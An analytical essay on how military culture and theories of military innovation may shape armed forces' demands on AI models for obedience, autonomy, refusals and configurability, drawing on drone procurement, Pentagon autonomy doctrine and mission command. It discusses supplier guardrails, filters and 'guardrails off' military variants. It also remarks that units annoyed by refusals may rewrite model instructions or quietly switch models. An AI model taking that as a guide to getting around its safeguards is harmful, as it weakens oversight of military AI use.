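# How Military Organizational Culture Shapes Demands on AI Obedience and Autonomy

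## What is military organizational culture, and how can it reach into an AI system?

Military organizational culture is the set of beliefs and habits that members of an armed service share about how to fight wars, who makes decisions and what counts as good conduct. Recruits absorb it in training, officers carry it from post to post, and it affects even ordinary matters such as who may fly an aircraft. It bears on artificial intelligence because armed forces now buy AI systems and have to tell suppliers how those systems should behave. Some of these systems are large language models, like those behind ChatGPT, which learn to produce text by training on enormous quantities of it. Someone has to decide how literally such a model should take an order, what it may do without asking, and whether it may ever decline. Armed services settled these questions for people long ago, but it is uncertain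 whether they will want the same answers for machines, and even more uncertain whether their wishes could change the models that everyone else uses.

Lonergan and Snyder (2025), in *Cultural Change in Military Organizations*, distinguish military culture from strategic culture. Strategic culture is a nation's assumptions about using force, which civilians share. Military culture begins with identity, including what kind of profession this is and what makes someone a warrior. They borrow from the scholar Elizabeth Kier the idea that a service's culture supplies "collective standards of relevance", a shared sense of what counts as a problem and what counts as a solution. Kier also rejected the idea of a single "military mind". If she is right, asking what "the military" wants from AI makes little sense without specifying which service, and sometimes which branch of it.

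Their example is cyber warfare. After the United States set up a joint Cyber Command in 2010, every service had to decide how to organize its cyber specialists. The Army created a new branch in 2014. The Air Force had already relabelled its communications career field, and the Navy created no separate career field until Congress intervened, nearly a decade after the Army's decision. The services all faced the same hackers, so the threat alone cannot explain why they organized differently.

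Culture also shapes what a service honours. Marta Kepe's *Considering Military Culture and Values When Adopting AI* (RAND, 2020) describes how the Pentagon planned a Distinguished Warfare Medal for drone pilots, then dropped the plan after it outraged combat veterans. Drone crews instead got a letter "R", for remote, to pin on noncombat medals.

Culture is easy to misuse as an explanation. An argument is circular if its only evidence for a habit is the behaviour that the habit is supposed to explain. A cultural explanation needs independent evidence of the habit, such as whom the service trains and promotes, and it has to hold up against more ordinary explanations like money and mission.

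### Two services and nearly the same drone

*Defense Acquisitions* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, examined the Air Force's Predator drone and the Army's Sky Warrior, a Predator variant built by the same contractor. Both were meant to find and attack enemy forces. Yet the Army wanted "point and click" flight controls, while the Air Force wanted "stick and rudder". Officials said this was because the Army used enlisted operators and the Air Force used trained pilots. The Air Force still used pilots in March 2016, when the Senate Armed Services Committee heard that its officer pilots flew the drones in units organized like a traditional flying squadron.

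With point and click, the operator tells the aircraft where to go and the aircraft flies itself there. The Army's choice of crew therefore led it to a more autonomous aircraft, including automatic takeoff and landing, and the two services needed separate ground stations. Sky Warrior's development was to cost nearly $570 million. In 2007 the Deputy Secretary of Defense ordered the services to merge the programmes, but they kept separate offices and funding. They were also reluctant to share the drones' equipment for intercepting enemy signals. When the Pentagon told them in January 2009 to study a single programme for this equipment, they replied the next month that, after more than 15 months of work and a dozen meetings, neither thought a joint programme made sense.

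GAO blames a system in which each service writes its own requirements and controls its own budget, and it never uses culture as an explanation. It also records that the Army wanted drones under its direct control. These are real rivals to a cultural explanation, but they do not explain very well why the Air Force thought that flying a drone from the ground was work for a pilot. Culture is a reasonable inference there, because the Air Force trains pilots and builds squadrons around them, which is evidence of its culture independent of its view on drones.

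The episode also helps distinguish three activities that discussions of military technology often conflate. Inventing a technology means making it work at all, and here a contractor did that. Adopting it means taking it into service. The Marine Corps did little more than this when it found that another Army drone, the Shadow, met its needs and bought it without changes. Specifying it means setting requirements for how it must behave, and nearly all of the dispute over Sky Warrior was about those requirements.

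Commercial firms invented language models and the Pentagon is well into adopting them, but their specification remains open. Because the product already exists when the military customer arrives, specification happens more through settings and contract terms than through blueprints, and an order can specify behaviour without any change to the code. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department in January 2026 to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, and a dispute with the AI company Anthropic came to a head within weeks.

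### Where a language model's behaviour is set

A supplier starts with base training, in which the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across a vast collection of writing. This gives the model language, general knowledge and many unexamined habits from its sources. The supplier controls this stage, and a defence customer normally accepts the resulting model without changing it.

Later training pushes the model towards an alignment target, the set of behaviours and values that the developer wants. People or other models compare possible answers, and the training makes the preferred sort more likely. This stage produces much of a model's readiness to follow instructions and most of its tendency to refuse. The supplier controls this layer too, though a customer can bargain over it. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says that the company was not giving the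 Pentagon "guardrails off" models or models without safety training. It adds that other AI developers had reduced or removed such guardrails for national security work and relied mainly on usage policies. A competitor's description deserves some caution, but it suggests that suppliers have made military variants, trained or configured differently from their public models.

Whoever deploys the model then gives it standing instructions, often called a system prompt, which the model receives before each user's message. The prompt might tell the model to assist the logistics staff, cite the regulation behind every answer, and keep to two pages. The military customer or its contractor would ordinarily write it. An officer can change the prompt in an afternoon because doing so doesn't change the trained model. But the prompt has less influence than it appears to, because the earlier training determines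 how faithfully the model follows it.

Filters are separate programs, usually called classifiers, that inspect requests to the model and its answers and block some of them, so a user may get nothing even when the model itself would have answered. Under the agreement that OpenAI described, the company runs and updates these filters itself. It can do so because the model runs only on remote cloud servers, never on an "edge" device such as a computer inside a drone. A supplier that handed over a copy to run on a drone would find its filters much harder to maintain. Where the model runs therefore largely determines who controls the filters.

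The usage policy is the supplier's contractual rule on what the customer may do. It lies outside the AI system, and the two sides negotiate it. OpenAI's contract allows the Pentagon to use its system for "all lawful purposes" but adds limits, one of which bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI says it could end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms. According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 bars companies from disabling deployed models, so it is unclear how far a supplier could enforce such a right by switching a model off.

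It is hard to tell how typical this agreement is, because the description is one company's account of its own deal and terms for classified work rarely become public in full. The rough pattern is that the supplier controls both kinds of training, the customer controls the instructions, whoever hosts the model controls the filters, and whichever side bargains harder sets the usage policy. An open-weight model, which anyone may download and retrain, is an exception because the customer can then control everything except the base training.

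A service's habits could get into a model through any of these layers. A staff section that likes short, unhedged answers can write that preference into the instructions. A procurement office that resents outside interference can press for looser filters or a looser contract. Those changes affect only the customer who asked for them, but a change to later training could reach other users if the supplier trains one model for everybody.

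### Four properties that come apart

Defence officials who want "control" over AI may mean any of several properties, and a system can be high in one and low in another. Reliability is a system's ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions. Obedience is its disposition to carry out instructions from authorized people, either literally or according to their intent. Configurability is how much the user can change the system's behaviour, and who else can change it. Autonomy is the range of decisions the system may take without further human input.

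An AI model can obey an order and still be unreliable. Suppose a captain asks a model to condense forty field reports into two pages on enemy positions. The model follows the ordered length and format but includes a battalion that none of the reports mentions. Whether a system is reliable also depends on whose requirement it is judged by. A filter that blocks every question about nerve agents, exactly as its designers required, is reliable by the supplier's requirement but fails a medic who asks how to treat a casualty.

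So a claim that a system is reliable means little unless it specifies whose requirements the system must meet. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, addresses a version of this problem. Its glossary defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended attacks to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission. The definition expressly excludes avoiding all risk by never engaging a target, which would make a weapon very safe but useless to its buyer.

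A system can be both autonomous and obedient. A drone that lands itself on command makes hundreds of small decisions without a pilot, all within its orders. Human control, meanwhile, does not guarantee reliability. John Young, then leaving office as the Pentagon's head of acquisition, complained that the Air Force had lost a third of all the Predators it ever bought. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Parting UAV Shot* reports that he attributed the Air Force's much higher loss rate than the Army's to the lack of automatic landing, which the Army had on its larger drones. The comparison is rough, since the two services did not fly identical aircraft under identical conditions, but it is still evidence against the assumption that keeping a person at the controls is the cautious choice.

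Configurability is the property most easily confused with obedience. Suppose a headquarters sets a model to withhold certain files from junior staff, and the model refuses a lieutenant's request for one. This looks like disobedience to the lieutenant, but the model is working as the headquarters configured it. A highly configurable system obeys whoever controls its settings, so how much of that control the supplier has matters a great deal to a commander.

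### Weapons, and chatbots for the staff

The Pentagon formally classifies the autonomy of weapons by who selects the target. Under its 2023 directive, a semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may by itself track and identify potential targets, suggest them to the operator, rank the ones selected, decide when to fire and home in on the target. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Operator-supervised weapons are autonomous weapons that let an operator step in and stop the attack before the damage becomes unacceptable.

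| Category | Who selects the target | The operator's part after activation |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator | Keeps the choice of targets or specific target groups |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon | Can intervene and end the attack |
| Autonomous, without supervision | The weapon | None needed |

Some cases don't fit the table neatly. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but "any tank of this model" does not. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) considers a hypothetical drone swarm sent against one such formation, whose tanks scatter in the twenty minutes before the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt the tanks one by one, or whether that would count as selecting new targets.

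Autonomous weapons don't depend on recent AI. The Israeli Harpy drone could detect and destroy radar emitters by itself in the early 1990s and arguably already met the definition. Whether a weapon counts as autonomous also depends on how it is used. Just Security describes the Altius, a drone from the American firm Anduril, as able to carry out a whole mission alone, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to attack. The Altius therefore reportedly serves as a semi-autonomous weapon. A military service's attitude to risk and command can influence whether it lets a weapon do everything it is capable of, but so can law and remaining technical weaknesses. The restriction alone does not show which of these is responsible.

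The directive does not cover systems that are not weapons, such as a chatbot that drafts orders or summarizes intelligence for staff officers. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) describes another use outside the directive, a pilot programme in which AI will help to manage classified material. Such systems produce text, which a person normally reads before anything happens. This is a safeguard only if the person checks the text, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it to be wrong, makes checking less likely. A chatbot is also harder to test than a missile, which has only a few jobs, because it will attempt almost anything an officer types. And while a missile's maker builds it to a military requirement from the start, a chatbot usually arrives with an alignment target,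 including refusals, that a company chose with civilian customers in mind.

The boundary is already disputed. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, but the 2023 version still seems to be the only public one. Under that version, a semi-autonomous weapon may rank targets for an operator, subject to rules on testing and human judgment. It is unclear whether any of those rules apply when a language model on a staff officer's laptop produces the same ranking.

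## How do theories of military innovation explain what armed forces accept and reject?

The Army and the Air Force bought closely related versions of the same drone but wanted different controls on it. Political scientists have argued since the 1980s about why armed forces adopt some new methods and reject others, and their theories give some basis for guessing what these organizations will want from AI. In *Military Innovation Studies*, Griffin (2017) describes the four schools into which Adam Grissom sorted the field in 2006. They emphasize civil-military relations, rivalry between services, competition within a service, and culture. Grissom also criticized all four for focusing mainly on top-down change.

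None of these scholars was writing about language models, so the predictions about AI below are extrapolations. They all assume that an armed force will ask for whatever behaviour avoids the problems that led it to resist earlier technologies. That assumption is plausible, but the theories don't establish it.

### Politicians, careers and rival services

Barry Posen's *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984) uses two theories to compare France, Britain and Germany between the world wars. Organization theory treats an army as a large bureaucracy that dislikes uncertainty and clings to its routines and independence. Balance-of-power theory holds that states respond to threats. Posen concluded that armed forces seldom innovate when left to themselves, but that frightened civilian leaders examine their plans and force changes. These leaders lack the technical knowledge to do this alone, so they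 rely on "mavericks", unorthodox officers inside the service. In the 1930s the Royal Air Force favoured bombers. Ministers who feared a German attack shifted money towards fighters, and Hugh Dowding, the head of Fighter Command, built the air defence system that Britain relied on in 1940.

For AI, this implies that the strongest demands will come from politicians and will change when the politicians do. Civilian leaders who fear falling behind a rival will want models that rarely refuse, whether or not the officers using them have complained. Defense Secretary Hegseth's January 2026 order on "any lawful use" fits this prediction but is weak support for it, because anyone deriving the prediction now already knows about the order.

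Officers may have their own reasons to dislike supplier control, including the uncertainty it creates. In a later essay that the Niskanen Center summarizes, Posen lists five sources of uncertainty for armed forces, including intervention by the civilians who fund them and the scarcity of realistic practice. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare include another source, which is whether outsiders the force depends on will work with it or "at cross purposes". A company that can adjust the filters on a deployed model is one of these outsiders.

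Stephen Rosen, in *Winning the Next War* (1994, first published in 1991), gave civilians much less credit for innovation. He pointed out that RAF officers had worked on defending Britain from the air since the First World War. In his account, peacetime innovation starts when respected senior officers form a "new theory of victory", which explains how their service will win the next war and which new tasks it must master. They then create a path to promotion for younger officers who specialize in those tasks. Change takes about as long as those officers need to reach senior rank, which can be a generation.

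His leading case is the US Navy's aircraft carriers. Admiral William Moffett had commanded a battleship before he took over naval aviation in 1921, so other admirals could not easily dismiss him as a crank. He fought to get flyers promoted, and a 1926 law reserved carrier commands for qualified aviators. An ambitious young officer could now fly aircraft and still hope to become an admiral.

Applied to AI, this theory predicts that an armed force's demands will depend on which officers it promotes. Specialists whose careers depend on autonomous systems will ask for wide autonomy and for settings that take expertise to use. Officers who rose through other skills will prefer an obedient assistant that leaves their jobs largely unchanged.

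Rivalry between services can also drive change. Griffin links this school to Andrew Bacevich's *The Pentomic Era* (1986), a study of the US Army in the 1950s, when nuclear weapons were drawing money and prestige to the Air Force. The Army reorganized each division into five battle groups meant to survive on an atomic battlefield, partly to show that it still had a role there, and gave up the design within a few years. Rivalry can make a service adopt something that doesn't work well. On this view, each service will want its own military variant of an AI model under its own control, even where one shared variant would be cheaper. The separate ground stations for Predator and Sky Warrior fit this pattern.

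### Culture as a filter

Elizabeth Kier's *Imagining War* (1997) argues that an army's culture shapes how it responds to constraints set by civilians. Many French politicians, especially on the left, saw a long-serving professional army as a danger to the republic, and in 1928 France cut compulsory service to one year. French officers concluded that conscripts with so little training could fight only a defensive, tightly controlled war. Kier argues that the one-year term did not force this conclusion, which came from what the officer corps already believed about conscripts.

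Porch, in *Military "Culture" and the Fall of France in 1940*, objects that France and Britain lost because they executed their doctrines badly, not because of the doctrines themselves. This weakens Kier's account of the defeat much more than her account of where the doctrine came from, which is the part that matters for AI.

Her theory predicts that different services under the same political order will have different requirements for AI. A staff used to detailed written orders would want a model that follows instructions to the letter, while a force that expects juniors to improvise would want one that works from the commander's intent, the stated purpose of an operation. Both models could comply fully with "any lawful use".

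Theo Farrell and Terry Terriff, in *The Sources of Military Change* (2002), ask how such a culture changes. As Griffin summarizes them, senior leaders can reshape it, an external shock can disrupt it, or the force can imitate other professional militaries. Farrell's case in the book is Ireland, whose fighters had won independence largely by guerrilla war. The new state still built a small conventional army modeled on those of much richer countries, because that was what a proper army was expected to look like. If imitation works the same way for AI, many allies will copy American requirements, including those written in response to U.S. disputes with American suppliers.

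Dima Adamsky's *The Culture of Military Innovation* (2010) shifts the focus from a service's culture to a nation's, comparing how the Soviet Union, the United States and Israel understood the arrival of precision weapons and modern sensors. The Americans built much of the technology first but were slow to work out what it meant for war. Soviet theorists worked that out early, while their own industry lagged behind. Israel used the new weapons in battle and developed its theory last. Adamsky attributes these differences to national styles of thinking, which suggests that the Pentagon will field capable AI models first and write rules for their behaviour later, often after something has gone wrong. This resembles the present situation, in which models are in wide use but their specification is still open.

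### The price of reorganizing, and change from below

Some technologies fail to spread because they are too hard to adopt. Michael Horowitz argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that adopters need both the money to buy or build a technology and the capacity to change their recruiting, training or operations. Aircraft carriers require a lot of both, and few navies have mastered them. Suicide bombing costs very little, yet long-established groups such as the Basque organization ETA never adopted it, while newer groups with fewer settled routines did. Horowitz argues that innovations requiring major organizational change can put even the wealthiest states at a disadvantage because their bureaucracies are inflexible.

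A chatbot is cheap to try, and it needs little reorganization if it only drafts what a staff officer used to draft. Horowitz's theory predicts that a large, old force will ask for models that have little autonomy and keep to existing formats and approval chains, because somebody must redesign a job for every additional decision a model takes. Smaller or newer forces should accept more autonomy sooner.

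Grissom objected that the four schools overlook how often soldiers change things without waiting for anyone senior. The theories are sometimes hard to classify as top-down or bottom-up. In Rosen's theory, admirals and generals start the change, yet Small Wars Journal's *Contemporary American Military Innovation* calls it bottom-up because it centres on competition among officers. Nina Kollars, whose work Griffin discusses, describes a clearer case of change from below. American soldiers in Vietnam, and later in Iraq, bolted armour and guns onto cargo trucks to protect their convoys from ambush. Kollars found that such improvising solved the immediate problem but did not necessarily produce lasting change. Sergio Catignani, studying the British Army in Afghanistan, argued that good local fixes can even reduce the pressure on an institution to learn.

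This suggests that units will demand the ability to configure models themselves. A unit that finds a model's refusals a nuisance will rewrite the model's instructions or quietly use another model, and headquarters may find out late or never.

### Where the predictions conflict

| Theory | Who sets the demand | What they ask of AI | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posen | Civilian leaders | Few refusals and fast fielding, on terms that change with the government | Services make the same demands first, or keep them unchanged under new leaders |
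| Rosen | Officers in a new career field | More autonomy as specialists gain rank | Demands for autonomy grow while promotions stay the same |
| Bacevich | Each service, with an eye on the others | Its own variant under its own control | Services volunteer to share one model and one set of settings |
| Kier | Officers steeped in existing doctrine | Behaviour that matches their habits of command | Services with different habits configure a model identically |
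| Farrell and Terriff | Leaders who imitate admired forces | The same requirements as the United States | Allies write different requirements to suit their own needs |
| Adamsky | National defence establishments | In the US, capability first and behavioural rules later | Detailed US rules on behaviour come before fielding |
| Horowitz | Organizations avoiding upheaval | Models that fit present procedures | A large, old force readily reorganizes around AI in peacetime |
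| Grissom | Units in the field | Settings they can change themselves | Units leave the settings alone when free to change them |

The sharpest conflict is between Posen and Kier. If Posen is right, a politician's demand for fewer refusals should take much the same form across the Pentagon, whereas Kier's theory implies that each service will interpret it in its own way and some may hardly act on it. One could test this by giving every service the same model under the same contract and comparing the standing instructions they write for it. The offices compared would have to do similar work, such as logistics, because a submarine crew and an infantry battalion might want different things for reasons unrelated to culture. The test would also require access that armed forces seldom give outsiders.

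Rosen's and Horowitz's theories imply different demands for autonomy. On Rosen's account, a new corps of specialists has a strong reason to want machines that take over important tasks, because those tasks justify the corps. On Horowitz's account, the rest of the organization has to rearrange itself around those machines and will resist them in favour of something less disruptive. Posen's and Grissom's theories conflict over configurability. Grissom emphasizes innovation from below, which would favour letting a sergeant rewrite a model's instructions. Posen emphasizes intervention by civilian leaders, and the same sergeant could undo something the defence secretary wanted.

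Several theories may be right about different layers of the system. Politicians could set the usage policy while service habits shape the standing instructions and units improvise around both. This is a sensible view of large organizations, but it makes the theories harder to refute, because almost any result would fit one of them.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command as a test

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth proposed a new headquarters for drones and robots, a plan that would test Rosen's claim about careers. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a four-star officer would lead it and that it would have "service-like authorities" to speed the adoption of autonomous systems. It would be the military's twelfth combatant command, according to *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* (Peniston, 2026). A combatant command directs forces from all the services,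 for a region or a function. Hegseth set up an interim team, Project Agincourt, to prepare for the new command. He also announced new occupational specialties in each military department, saying that the Pentagon needed "career paths for a new generation of autonomous warfighters".

The team's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, followed with a one-page memo dated 30 November. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, lists its deadlines:

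- by 4 December 2026, direct the services on career fields and ratings for robotics
- by 31 December, confer with Congress on the command's proposed acquisition and service-like authorities
- by 7 January 2027, nominate a commander
- by 1 October 2027, reach initial operational capability

Career fields came first on the schedule, which is encouraging on Rosen's theory but proves little. A career field lets people enter at junior ranks, but Rosen thought the decisive factor was whether they could reach senior ones. American combatant commands don't ordinarily control that, because the services run the promotion boards. Special Operations Command has had its own acquisition powers for decades, yet its officers still depend on their parent services for promotion. Whether "service-like authorities" will include any say over promotions therefore matters more than the commander's rank.

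The early signs from the Army are mixed at best. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a Carnegie Endowment study, reports that members of the Army's AI scholar programme have had worse promotion outcomes than the Army at large. Steckler expects the graduate-level requirements for the Army's new AI officers to yield too few of them, and notes that its new robotics technicians won't serve below brigade level, so most small units will have none. The Army is also still working out in practice what the technicians are for. Tucker (2026), in *The real job of the Army's new 'robotics technicians' is constant adaptation*, reports that the Special Forces' training chief thinks battlefield autonomy requires more than drone pilots and mechanics. Technicians would presumably want systems they can reconfigure themselves, as Rosen's theory predicts, but their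 wishes would carry much weight only if the Army promoted them.

Appointing a conventional general to lead the command would not count against Rosen's theory, since Moffett came from battleships. The theory would lose support if the command transformed how the services fight while its specialists still rose no higher than major, or if it promoted them generously and the services fought as before. Neither result could be clear before the 2030s.

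Posen's theory better explains the proposal's origins. A civilian secretary announced it, citing the war in Ukraine, and had already ordered a single manager for unmanned systems that summer (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). Hegseth's chosen agents, West and Strasiser, are plausible mavericks. West is a Marine veteran and former energy trader, and Strasiser is an enlisted Navy SEAL. But Congress is also civilian, and it controls the funding. The start-up funds depend on a budget bill whose passage is in doubt (Myers, 2026, *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command*). After the November elections, Myers (2026), in *Cancellations, investigations, and even impeachment could be ahead under Democratic Congress*, listed the command among projects that could collapse without funding. West and Strasiser wrote that if Congress passes no legislation, the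 secretary can delegate the authorities he already has. A later secretary could presumably revoke that delegation.

A memo of 1 October, a day after Hegseth's speech, directs the Army's vice chief of staff to establish the Army's own Futures and Autonomous Systems Command (Scanlon, 2026, *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare*). The rivalry school could read this as a service protecting its territory. It could equally be obedience, because Hegseth wants every service to set up a component of the new command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command*). Only the Army's response to a request to hand over a programme or a budget will show which explanation is right.

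Kier's account implies that the services will carry out the order on career fields differently, as they did with cyber specialists, and that each will decide by its own standards whether a robotics expert is a kind of pilot, officer or mechanic. Farrell and Terriff describe leaders who, like Hegseth, try to reshape a military's culture by pointing to another country's war. On Adamsky's view, it is typically American that Hegseth announced the command before Project Meridian, launched in the same speech, could study what future war will look like. Horowitz's theory suggests that the one-year timetable is optimistic, given how many units would have to retrain. Grissom's work suggests that Hegseth's most important promise is to move decisions and money closer to frontline units, because otherwise the command would only add another headquarters.

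The mission that West and Strasiser describe in their memo concerns scale, cost and adaptation, but not how much an autonomous system may decide or when it should stop and ask.

### Peacetime habits and wartime pressure

Steckler's study covers the full range of obstacles to military AI, using autonomous drones as the example. Steckler drew on experience as an Army aviation officer and on interviews with officials, companies, academics and Ukrainian soldiers. Steckler identifies eight barriers, including culture, bureaucracy, testing and weak industrial capacity.

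The main cultural case is the Army's attempt to pair Apache attack helicopters with Shadow drones. In Iraq in 2006, an Army aviation brigade teamed Apaches with drones, and its commander recalled that mission success rose from 80 percent to as much as 95 percent. From 2014 the Army tried to make such pairing routine, but it treated the Shadow as an extra pair of eyes for the helicopter crew. One officer said the aim was to give drone operators a "gun pilot mentality". The pairing soon proved to add little in combat, and some units left their Shadows at home when they deployed. The Army still continued the effort until 2025, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. In 2021 it named Steckler's own squadron its top aviation battalion, partly for its commitment to the idea.

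Steckler reports that the Shadow took a long time to launch, coped badly with wind and rain, and gave already busy pilots more to do. These technical problems explain why crews rejected the drone, but not why the Army kept praising the programme for years afterwards. Steckler blames the continued praise on a culture that promotes people who report success and gives junior leaders no good channel for bad news. Such a culture would be a serious handicap with AI models, because often only the person using them can see their failures.

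Steckler argues that these habits survive peacetime and even limited war, but that a total war against an equal would reduce most of the barriers. Political resistance would disappear early, bureaucracy would speed up, and commanders would cling to familiar methods at first and then give way. The high cost of American labour, dependence on Chinese components and some technical problems would remain. The main evidence is from Ukraine. Senior Ukrainians initially resisted cheap first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera, until experience at the front persuaded them. Ukraine has since cut its approval time for uncrewed systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks.

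That argument fits Posen's theory, in which threat makes civilians intervene, better than it fits Rosen's. Rosen thought wartime innovation was difficult because a force in combat has little time and often cannot tell whether its methods are working until it finds a better way to measure success. Steckler supplies some evidence for Rosen's view. American forces took years to adapt in Iraq and Afghanistan, and delays in supplying mine-resistant vehicles led to hundreds of deaths. According to a defence official, the captain of a US warship put off installing an AI software update during the fighting with Yemen's Houthis in 2024 because of uncertainty about using it in combat. These were limited wars, so they don't contradict Steckler's claim about a war for survival, but the warship example shows that danger can also make a commander more cautious about AI.

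Such a war would not necessarily increase the demand for autonomy either. Steckler expects it to favour large numbers of cheap, human-piloted drones, with fully autonomous ones still in development, and notes that Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025. A Ukrainian soldier explained the tolerance for failure by saying, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." That works for a cheap drone with a pilot, but Steckler thinks commanders would still insist on some minimum of safety and reliability for a system that acts on its own near friendly troops, however desperate the war.

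### Explaining adoption is not explaining behaviour

The evidence for these theories is weaker than their proponents suggest. Posen's study covers three countries over two decades, and much of the later work returns to the same interwar years. Scholars also tend to choose famous episodes that several theories can explain. Rosen attributes the American aircraft carrier to the careers Moffett built for flyers. But Congress reserved carrier commands for aviators, which fits Posen's theory, and the Navy was also resisting General Billy Mitchell's campaign for an independent air force, as the rivalry school would expect. Griffin, who admires the field, concedes that it has become intricate and even contradictory.

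In a dissertation, Sickler makes a different criticism, that existing approaches either play down technology or separate it from the social process of innovation. This problem matters more for AI than it did for tanks because a language model's behaviour can change after delivery, through a new prompt or a retrained version. Adoption is therefore no longer a single decision with a clear date.

The biggest gap in these theories is that they explain whether a force adopts a technology but very little, directly, about how the force will require it to behave. Kier comes closest, because doctrine partly determines who may decide what. The other theories apply to obedience or refusal only on the assumption that a force will request whatever eases adoption. Research on what soldiers would trust, such as a study in the Australian Army, addresses required behavior more directly. The older theorists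 had little reason to address it, because a force considering aircraft in 1930 did not have to decide whether the machines should be able to question orders.

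## How much initiative do armed forces allow subordinates, and would they allow it to machines?

Many Western forces now teach mission command, in which a superior states the purpose of an operation and subordinates choose how to achieve it. Under the older alternative, detailed command, headquarters makes most of the decisions and tells subordinates both what to do and how to do it. Kier's theory implies that forces will carry these habits over to AI, so that those used to mission command will want systems that follow the intent of an order and those used to detailed command will want systems that follow its letter. This is far from certain, because some of the arrangements that allow forces to tolerate an independent-minded lieutenant don't work on a machine.

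### A Prussian idea with a disputed history

The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019), its main manual on the subject, traces the idea to the reforms that followed Napoleon's defeat of Prussia at Jena. The historian David Stahel, in *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)*, starts later and gives a more complicated account. In December 1858 Prince William, the new regent, told Prussia's generals that intervening too early stopped their subordinates from learning independence. Prince Friedrich Karl, a corps commander, embraced this idea. He liked to tell of a staff officer who had calmly carried out an order. A general told the officer that the king had made him a staff officer so that he would know when to disobey.

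The change also had practical causes. The Singapore Ministry of Defence's *Genesis of Mission Command* explains that battles had grown larger and faster and weapons reached further, so Prussian commanders could no longer see or direct everything themselves.

Conservative officers known as "normal-tacticians" objected that a modern infantry attack was too complicated to improvise and wanted binding drills. The army's 1888 manual favored independence, but the argument continued well into the next century. German officers learned to treat passivity as a worse fault than a wrong decision.

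Practice in the field was often different. Stahel draws on Marco Sigg, who studied three German divisions of the Second World War and found little independent action at the lower levels. Radio and commanders who led from the front left less need for it. In 1944 a German head of training put the proportion at 95 percent adherence to orders and 5 percent deviation. Some senior generals, by contrast, were too independent and pursued their own plans while pretending to follow a general order to destroy the enemy. Independence therefore shrank wherever headquarters could communicate with its units, and it did the most damage where ambitious people had vague orders. Machines will certainly receive vague orders too, even if, as far as anyone knows, they lack that kind of ambition.

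### What current doctrine asks of a subordinate

The U.S. Army has preferred mission command since the 1980s, and its 2019 manual bases it on seven principles: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. The commander's intent is normally a brief paragraph giving the purpose of the operation and the situation the commander wants at the end, often with a few key tasks. Soldiers two levels down should be able to remember it.

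Disciplined initiative means following the plan until it no longer fits the situation. A subordinate who has time should then report the change and recommend what to do. If the subordinate cannot reach the commander, or has only moments to seize an opportunity, the Army requires them to depart from the order and act within the commander's intent.

How far it loosens control depends on the job, though. Landing troops by helicopter needs exact timing, so commanders control it closely, while a pursuit leaves plenty of room for initiative. Commanders also have to consider how well trained and trusted the unit is, and how legally and ethically ambiguous the situation is.

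The British Army also adopted mission command in the 1980s, largely under General Nigel Bagnall, and describes it in similar terms. British doctrine has applied the idea to machines. In *JDP 0-30.2*, a manual on uncrewed aircraft that has since been withdrawn, the UK Ministry of Defence defined an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" and called a system that only follows preset rules "automated". The Israeli Harpy drone arguably meets the Pentagon's looser definition of an autonomous weapon, but would presumably have counted as automated under the British one. The ministry added that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any.

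Doctrine is an unreliable guide to how officers behave. The Strategy Bridge's *U.S. Army Mission Command at a Crossroads* (2019) judged that the Army's culture had not yet fully embraced mission command. General Townsend, then head of the command that writes Army doctrine, admitted that many soldiers found it "confusing or insincere", according to the U.S. Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command*. The Army's manuals may therefore be poor evidence of what it will want from AI.

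### Why a superior can risk delegating

Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, analyses delegation as a relationship between a principal, who assigns work, and an agent, who does it. His book *Armed Servants* (2003) is about American civilian leaders and their armed forces. *Agency Theory*, an article on whether his ideas suit African democracies, explains them in detail. Feaver calls it "working" when agents do what the principal wants and "shirking" when they pursue other goals, even if they work hard and succeed. Whether agents shirk depends on how far their preferences differ from the principal's, whether they expect the principal to notice, and whether they expect punishment.

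Feaver's theory is about the top of the hierarchy, but *War is Governance*, a law review article, finds similar conflicts of interest within the chain of command, so it is reasonable to apply the theory to a captain and a sergeant. Applying it to a captain and a machine is harder to justify, but it helps show which of the usual safeguards would be missing.

A principal can choose and train agents to want roughly what it wants, and it can monitor them. Feaver's monitoring methods range from limiting what agents may decide, through audits and outsiders who raise the alarm, to taking the authority back. Punishments include budget cuts, forced retirement and courts-martial. Autonomy itself serves as a reward. *More Is Not Always Better* (Harnly, 2021) summarizes Feaver as saying that principals give more of it to agents who work and less to agents who shirk.

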